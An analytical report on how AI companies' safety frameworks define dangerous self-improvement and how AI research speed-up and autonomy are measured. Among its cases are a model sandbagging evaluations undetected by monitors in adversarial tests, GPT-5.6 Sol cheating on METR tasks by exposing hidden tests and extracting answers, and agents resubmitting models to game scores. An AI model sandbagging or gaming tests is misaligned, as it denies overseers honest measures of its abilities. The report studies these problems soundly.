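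The complaint about measurement is also mostly right. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, and its own example is ambiguous. It previewed o1 in September 2024 and o3 that December, about 14 weeks apart, but released the full versions about 19 weeks apart. A fifth of the time is just under three weeks by the preview dates and just under four by the release dates. The problem gets worse if companies release many small updates, because OpenAI would have to decide how many of them make up a generation.

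The critique also cites an estimate of progress in training efficiency whose confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range, and suggests that even a fivefold acceleration might fall within the uncertainty. This goes too far, because if a method misjudges the old pace and the new one in the same way, much of the error cancels out in the comparison. A sustained fivefold change would probably be visible in several measures at once, though a doubling would be much harder to detect.

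The critique proposes a simpler rule, to halt when AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. A good researcher might need about that long to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference. An independent body would do the testing. The rule is clearer than OpenAI's, but it would replace a measure of speed with a measure of what AI can do alone. AI tools that made researchers far faster but could not finish a two-month project would never trigger it. Testers would also need a good set of two-month tasks and reliable figures for how long people take to do them, which would be expensive to produce.

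### How OpenAI has rated its models

OpenAI first applied the 2025 framework to o3 and o4-mini. It found that neither model reached High in any of its three categories: self-improvement, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons.

By September 2026 OpenAI's models were much stronger, but the evidence still suggested that they fell short of High capability in self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. This was a meaningful improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

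OpenAI had expected debugging to be an early sign of research ability, because it often means searching through a lot of information without building anything new. The other four tests cover optimising low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model within five hours, and solving machine learning competition problems. Astra outperformed Sol at training the small model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show Astra could design and carry out a full-scale training run.

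All five tests measure what the model can do by itself, while the High threshold is about how much it helps researchers, so OpenAI is in effect using autonomy tests as a stand-in for uplift. The two are related, since a model that can fix a bug alone will usually save somebody time. But a researcher might get most of the benefit from a model that finds the likely cause and leaves the repair to them. And a model might pass every test but save little time at work if people had to spend hours explaining each task and checking the result.

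OpenAI's data on actual use seem more relevant. In August, its agents were working more than three days for every human workday, so each researcher had several assistants' worth of agent time, though the agents weren't necessarily as good as mid-career engineers. Three days after publishing Astra's scores, the company announced that it had an automated research intern. This doesn't contradict the scores, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but "intern" is a modest title for a system that can do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days.

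A score below the threshold could also be misleading if a model deliberately did badly. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could do this in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this isn't evidence that Astra hid its research ability, but it does make the result less reassuring. OpenAI's framework treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and the company plans to use a cautious upper estimate when it suspects that a model is holding back. The 2025 analysis recommends a safety margin for every test, which would be a better approach if monitors can't be relied on to notice when a model is holding back.

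Outside testing could help, but OpenAI reports none for self-improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested Astra's biological abilities, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking, but OpenAI ran all five self-improvement tests itself. The May critique had also criticized the GPT-5.5 system card for this lack of outside testing. Tests based on confidential experiments are harder to share with outside testers, but METR's access at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders study its research.

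Astra's hacking rating affected its use in research more than its self-improvement scores did. Because of that rating, OpenAI had to evaluate Astra's alignment before using it widely as an internal coding agent, and had to monitor its tool use. The self-improvement scores alone would not have triggered either measure.

### The rewrite and OpenAI's proposed standards

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the existing version, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover safeguards during both training and deployment, and to better suit the abilities of future models.

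By late October there was still no sign that OpenAI had published a replacement. In September, it was still assessing Astra against the existing thresholds. On 29 October it updated its Model Spec, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* shows that this is a separate document on how models should behave. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate and sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The 2025 definitions of High and Critical therefore seem to have remained in force while OpenAI was warning that AI had begun to speed up its research.

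In September the company also proposed standards for the whole industry. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". He asked governments to develop common ways of measuring progress towards it and to agree on when development should slow down or stop. He wrote that safety should come first if companies could not meet the agreed standards without slowing down.

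Lehane defines fully autonomous self-improvement as AI systems independently driving one generation of more capable AI after another. This autonomy criterion is narrower than OpenAI's own Critical threshold. A model could reach Critical if AI systems doing research under human supervision made progress five times faster for several months, but that research would not be fully autonomous in Lehane's sense. Governments that adopted his definition might therefore leave out the fast, supervised research that OpenAI has promised to halt.

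It may also leave out what OpenAI plans to build. According to Fortune, the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028 would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Lehane writes that humans would supervise such systems. A supervised system could still be a superhuman research scientist, and the present framework would then require OpenAI to stop. OpenAI will have to either specify its Critical safeguards before it reaches its own goal or change the threshold.

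The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants Congress to mandate testing standards and independent assessments for the most advanced systems. If these covered self-improvement, they could correct one weakness of the framework, which is that OpenAI alone judges whether it has reached its own threshold. But Lehane does not suggest a number for how much acceleration is too much, so an assessor would still need a definition.

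### Other developers and the EU Code of Practice

Outside the three leading companies, most developers either base their threshold for AI research on autonomy or don't have one. The comparison below covers frameworks that developers published in 2024 and 2025, some of which may have changed since. It also covers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act.

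| Developer or code | How it treats AI research | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Sets a threshold for AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models | Autonomy |
| Microsoft | Includes AI research among the expert tasks that a model might complete alone, under "Advanced Autonomy" | Autonomy |
| Magic | Lists AI research as a threat separate from replication, and begins full testing once a model passes a set score on coding problems | The coding score measures neither |
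| Meta | Covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons | Neither |
| xAI | Covers misuse and loss of control, partly through tests of honesty, with no threshold for research ability | Neither |
| EU Code of Practice | Lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of severe risk, but lets companies set their own thresholds | Autonomy, without a fixed threshold |

Amazon's threshold is close to Google's 2025 wording, "fully automate", but has no condition on cost. It would be hard to reach, because the process would not be fully automatic if people still did even one essential part of the work. AI could more than double the pace of Amazon's research without crossing the threshold.

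Microsoft's broader category might give an earlier warning, because a model might be able to complete long professional tasks in many fields before it could replace an AI researcher. But the category could miss a system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else.

Meta and xAI would have to detect the danger through its effects. If automated research produced a model that could help with weapons, their weapons thresholds might still apply to it, but neither company would have a research threshold to warn it that such models were about to arrive much faster. xAI's honesty tests could help detect a model that might sabotage research, but they provide little evidence about whether the model can do the research.

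The EU Code partly fills this gap for xAI, which signed the safety chapter and so agreed to consider the automation of AI research when it assesses severe risks. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Code does not specify how much automation is dangerous, and it has no separate test for AI that makes research much faster while people stay involved.

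## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

Telling whether AI has crossed a speed threshold requires estimating what researchers would have achieved without it, which nobody can observe. A randomised trial makes this estimate by randomly choosing which people or tasks can use AI and comparing them with the rest. AI companies mostly rely on staff surveys and counts of AI-written code, which are easier to collect but tend to give higher estimates of the speedup.

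### Randomised trials

In an early-2025 trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and features they meant to work on and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

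The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues fixed each task before the coin flip because AI can inflate many measures of output. It may write longer code that does the same thing, or lead a developer to split one change into three. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger sample, 4,867 developers in trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that those with an AI autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks. The margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way, and a count of completed tasks can rise because the tasks get smaller. Less experienced developers gained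 more, which may partly explain why the veterans in Becker's study, who worked on code they knew well, did so badly with AI.

The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the tools have changed so much. But the gap between belief and measurement is still important. These developers had just done the work, some of it with AI and some without, and they still thought AI had sped them up.

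METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

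METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. More developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

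A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If all ten go into the trial, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the developer holds back the three tasks with the 80% saving, the measured saving is only 10%. The measured saving could even shrink as AI improves, because developers would hold back more of the tasks it does well.

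Time also became harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken them. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with better pay would persuade more developers to follow the rules, but would cost more. Giving all developers the same set of tasks would stop them from choosing their tasks, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

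### Much more code, slightly more software

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusal by studying people who choose to adopt AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The gains from AI were very large at the start of the production process and small at the end.

| What the developers produced | Output with autocomplete and AI agents, compared with no AI |
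|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. They didn't use people from the same year because many who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The method's weakness is that developers choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as they start a big project. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and on the day of adoption. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check whether adopting any new tool produces the same jump.

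The gains probably shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one can hardly replace the other. With equal weights on the two, the constant-elasticity formula implies that an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 26%. Pull requests rose by more than that, probably because agents help with the later stages too.

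The gains shrank again once the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. Either the extra apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet.

An AI company, by contrast, can use a better training method the day it is ready, without having to attract customers. The study also leaves out software that companies write only for themselves, which is most of what an AI researcher writes. A release may now contain more improvements than it used to, in which case 1.3x is too low. The figure is still good evidence that lines of code and commits can greatly overstate the gain in finished work, but for these reasons it isn't an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

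### Asking the staff

Surveys are the most common source of figures for the AI companies. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% productivity gain, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The well-known 4x figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

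The condition about projects is needed because a reported speed-up can overstate how much value AI adds. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work and uses AI to build a small website in the other four. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and her whole week's work 156, so she could truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9x. But she would never have spent three weeks on the website. If it is worth no more than four hours of her usual work, AI hasn't increased the value of her week.

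To test how much the distinction between speed and value matters, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. For one of the value questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's polls think about the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because AI made them easy, which would raise their answers.

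Asking people about value doesn't ensure that their answers are accurate. Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected.

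The way a company runs a survey can also bias the answers in its favor. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The question was about autonomy, but a survey about uplift could have the same flaws. METR found that the lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested a higher risk. One of them never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

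METR recommends that surveys use neutral wording and larger samples, and let respondents choose their own percentages. It also suggests asking managers or productivity specialists, who may judge a team's gains more soberly than its members do.

Records of what people did with AI don't depend on memory, but they still don't show how valuable the work was. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records from seven METR technical staff and estimated that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people choose to use AI on tasks where it saves the most time and also do other work.

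### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Google reported in 2026 that AI generates half of its new code. Anthropic's figure is over 80%, but its leaders have also said 90% or more. Both of Anthropic's figures may be right, because the lower one covers only code merged into its main codebase, while the higher one includes scripts and experimental code. Comparing two companies' shares is therefore risky unless they count the same kinds of code.

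The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much total output has grown. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 20 and AI writes 80, AI's share is 80% and total output is unchanged. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 400, the share is again 80%, but output has risen fivefold. Even total output wouldn't show how long she spent checking the AI's work or whether the extra lines were needed.

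Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If exactly 80% of that was Claude's, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers who have handed most of their coding to AI are unlikely to be typing more than before. A better explanation, which Anthropic gives, is that the remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that its system fails to identify. Anthropic also calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

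### From researcher uplift to acceleration

Even a perfect measure of how much AI speeds up researchers would not be enough to work out how much it speeds up AI progress. One reason is that AI does some work that nobody would have done without it. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long. Reducing errors for customers may also contribute very little to developing the next model.

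Another part comes from waiting for compute. Suppose a researcher needs two days to write the code for an experiment, then waits five days for chips to become free and the experiment to run. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, she writes the code four times as fast, but the result arrives after 5.5 days instead of seven, which is only 1.27 times as fast. She could use the wait to prepare more experiments. But if her colleagues do the same and the company buys no more chips, the queue gets longer. METR's trials would miss this delay because they measured only the time people spent working.

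The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of the acceleration each measured gain would bring with a fixed supply of chips. The last column again uses an elasticity of 0.5 and a labour weight of 0.4.

| Measured or reported gain | Researcher uplift | Pace, square-root rule | Pace, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22x | 1.10x | 1.08x |
| METR's survey, lowest value question | 1.4x | 1.18x | 1.13x |
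| METR's survey, highest value question | 2x | 1.41x | 1.25x |
| METR's survey, speed question | 3x | 1.73x | 1.36x |
| Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview | 4x | 2.00x | 1.43x |

Only the poll shows a doubling, and only under the more generous formula. Asking about speed rather than value changes the result almost as much as switching formulas does. The rows also cover different people using different models, and only the last covers staff at a leading AI company, so the table doesn't establish the true figure.

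The conversion could also give too low a figure. Surveys ask people about their own work, so they may miss improvements that agents make without much human involvement. METR adds that surveys may also miss gains from reorganising a company around AI.

### Separating AI from hiring and chips

A laboratory can also estimate AI's contribution from the pace of progress. It would measure how fast its methods are improving, for example by how much less compute it needs each year to reach a fixed score. It would then estimate how much of any speed-up came from extra staff and chips, and attribute the rest to AI.

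Suppose the pace has doubled over two years, while research staff has grown 1.5-fold and compute for experiments has doubled. Under the square-root rule, the extra staff and compute alone would have multiplied the pace by √(1.5 × 2), or about 1.73. AI's contribution is then 2/1.73, or about 1.15x.

But good ideas may also have become harder to find. If that alone would have cut the pace by a fifth, staff and chips would have raised it only to 1.39x, and AI's contribution would be 1.44x. The same records fit a researcher uplift of 1.3x or 2.1x, depending on how much harder ideas have become to find, which nobody can check directly. A laboratory can still compare the estimate with its staff surveys. If employees report 4x and the estimate from the records is 1.3x, either the surveys are too high or the model of progress is wrong.

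The laboratory lacks a control group, which would be a similar company doing the same research at the same time without AI. Its rivals all use AI, and its own past is a poor substitute because it had fewer chips, fewer people and easier problems then.

An AI company could create a control group by taking AI away from some of its teams. This would slow its research only slightly. If AI doubles a team's output, withdrawing it from 5% of the researchers for three months would reduce the company's research labour by 2.5% over that time. By the square-root rule, research would slow by about 1.3%. METR has suggested a similar approach for future surveys, in which randomly chosen respondents would lose their AI tools for a month.

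The results would be hard to interpret, however. A control team without AI would still use the faster training code that another team's agents had written, which would raise its productivity and make AI's effect look too small. An error in the other direction is just as likely, because people who have worked with agents for two years may have lost the habits they used to rely on. One Anthropic employee reported in 2026 having written no code for about five months. Taking AI away from such a person would measure how much productivity the company would lose without AI now, which may be much more than it gained by adopting AI.

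A gentler approach would be to give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would object. But the comparison would measure only the newest model's improvement over the previous one, and a few weeks may be too short for better research to show up in results.

### What an outside auditor could repeat

Anyone with enough money can repeat METR's two developer trials, and METR has published the data from both. But such trials measure how much AI helps open-source programmers, who don't use a laboratory's private tools or have to wait for its chips. To run one inside a laboratory, an auditor would need the company's permission and the cooperation of staff who may not want to give up AI.

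Outsiders can repeat only part of the study of GitHub developers. The code and releases are public, but Demirer and colleagues also used Microsoft's internal records to find out when people adopted each tool. If an AI lab opened its own records to an auditor, the auditor could apply the same method there and follow the work from lines of code to finished experiments.

A staff survey would be the easiest method to repeat, because METR has published its questions and a survey costs little. The auditor should choose whom to ask and receive the answers directly, so that the company can't follow up only with the people whose answers it finds worrying. An auditor with access to the code could also recount the share that AI wrote, but that figure would be less useful, though precise.

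Estimating acceleration takes the most access. For METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with researchers, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced by ETV Bharat. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR acknowledges that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, so another auditor with the same access might reach a different figure.

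The auditor also needs the freedom to publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it without removing anything. For the October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

More regular figures may follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how they allocate compute. Outside evaluators working within Anthropic are to monitor such figures. Mint reported one of the first, that about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. An auditor would also need to know how fast total research compute was growing to separate AI's contribution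 from that of new chips.

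## Measuring whether AI can do research alone

Testing autonomy takes less cooperation than testing uplift, because the testers need only the model, a task and some computers. A convincing test uses a realistic task and gives the AI no human help once it starts. People with the right skills must also attempt the task under similar conditions, or nobody can tell what the score means. The testers also have to check how the AI got its result, because an agent that can edit files and run programs can often raise its score without doing the work.

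It is hard to meet all of these conditions at once. An automatic score makes it easy to repeat a task and compare AI and human results, but research problems rarely come with such a score. A realistic project may have no agreed score, and few experts can spend months on a project to provide a comparison.

### Research tasks with a score

Google DeepMind used the RE-Bench benchmark to test Gemini 3 Pro. A program scores the solutions, so testers can compare agents with human experts under time limits, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

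Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on the time limit. In RE-Bench's 2024 results, the best agents outscored the experts when both had two hours but scored lower when both had 32, so the two-hour result alone could have suggested that AI had already overtaken the experts. An agent can write and run code within minutes, so it gets through many attempts while a person is still reading the instructions, but the person may learn more from each attempt.

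METR still uses RE-Bench's several-hour tasks as part of a larger set, but they are now short for testing the strongest models. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do software tasks that take people at least 16 hours.

Anthropic also tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

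Anthropic warns that Claude's 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a program wastes 98% of its running time, removing the waste makes it 50 times as fast, but a program that wastes half its time can at most be made twice as fast. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for expensive training runs, so the result doesn't mean that Claude can speed up real training runs by the same factor.

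Comparing the models with each other and with the human researcher is more useful because they all start from the same code. These comparisons show that Claude has become extremely good at this job. But the human figure shows only how long a person takes to reach a fourfold improvement, not how far they would get in a week. Anthropic also sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test covers only the middle of the research process.

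### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon combines results from many tasks into a single length of time. To find out how long each task takes people, METR usually hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at each task length. One way to write it is

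chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance with a four-hour task and a 20% chance with a 16-hour task. Its 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is only one hour.

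A time horizon of four hours refers to how long tasks take the people METR hires, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace an employee for half a day, because METR's hires are new to each project, and an employee who knew the code might finish a "four-hour" task much sooner.

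The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and have clear goals that a program can check. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now gives a doubling time of about four months.

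### Why the longest estimates are unreliable

Models improved faster than METR could add long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

The task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time is easy to find when the model passes the short tasks and fails the long ones. If it passes most of the long ones too, that length lies beyond the data, and estimating it from the curve depends on a few results. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take 24 hours and β is 1. Based on those tasks, a model that passes seven would have a horizon of 56 hours, and passing one more would raise it to 96 hours.

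The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons fell between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The task topics were public, so a developer could improve its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar material. One reader replied that the evidence for exponential progress also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data. That is a good defence of the trend, but a company applying a capability threshold needs a reliable figure for a single model.

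### Counting cheats as failures or successes

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

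METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures can underestimate a model, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives a model credit for work it didn't do.

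METR's usual rule seems the most sensible for an autonomy criterion. A company can't leave research to a system that fakes results whenever it can, even if it could have done the work properly, because somebody would have to check everything it produced. But a low score under this rule might reflect dishonesty rather than inability, and a developer could remove the dishonesty with a little more training. METR also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

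METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It had to infer this mainly from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI abilities, because the test designed to measure autonomy no longer gave a usable result.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tried to make the task itself realistic. They took the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so an AI agent could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

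The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, working in OpenClaw, a harness that can run models from different companies. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. It read the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a complete paper. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the engineering.

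Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, so the problem lay in what the agents did next. One question was how to detect when the inputs to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. After a few methods failed, the agent argued that no method of that kind could work, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

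The agents also gave up early on promising work. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that AI can recognise good research before it can produce it.

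Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and found most of the same problems. This agent used real data, whereas the earlier one had mostly used artificial data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research. Stronger models have also come out since.

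The study also didn't compare the agents with humans working under the same conditions. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher with only six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the main objections concerned their judgement, not how much they had done. This is a fairly convincing explanation of why the papers failed, but it doesn't show how far the agents fell short of a person with the same deadline.

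### Ten problems with benchmarks

A month later, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported a much better result with the same model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small models to stop misbehaving. The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each one in about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could see each method's score and continued for up to 48 hours.

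The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on tests the agents had never seen, and mostly preserved the models' other abilities. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison was unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see its score and improve it. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas for each problem. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved their scores by two points, the best score would be about five points too high. The tests that the agents hadn't seen make it unlikely that luck explains the whole improvement, but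 they don't make the comparison with people fair.

Cost is a stronger argument for the agents. Five agents cost about $960 in AI use for 48 hours, at roughly $4 an hour each, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's pay rate of $150 an hour. Even if the agents' methods were only as good as the researchers', a company could afford to try far more methods by using agents.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the cheating monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents were not trying especially hard to avoid detection.

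In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an automated test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This resembles AI helping to build a stronger successor, but people had chosen the behaviours and the test, and the unfinished model had already received some training in good behaviour.

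Opus 4.8 did well at one kind of research and badly at the other, which suggests that the main difference was in the tasks. People had already decided how to measure success for Chen's agents, so the agents learned within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Anthropic's earlier project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one supports this explanation. Its agents closed 97% of a measured performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

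Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research is harder to supervise, so AI could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A test that rewarded convincing results would then overestimate what AI could safely do alone.

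### Why tests saturate before AI can do the job

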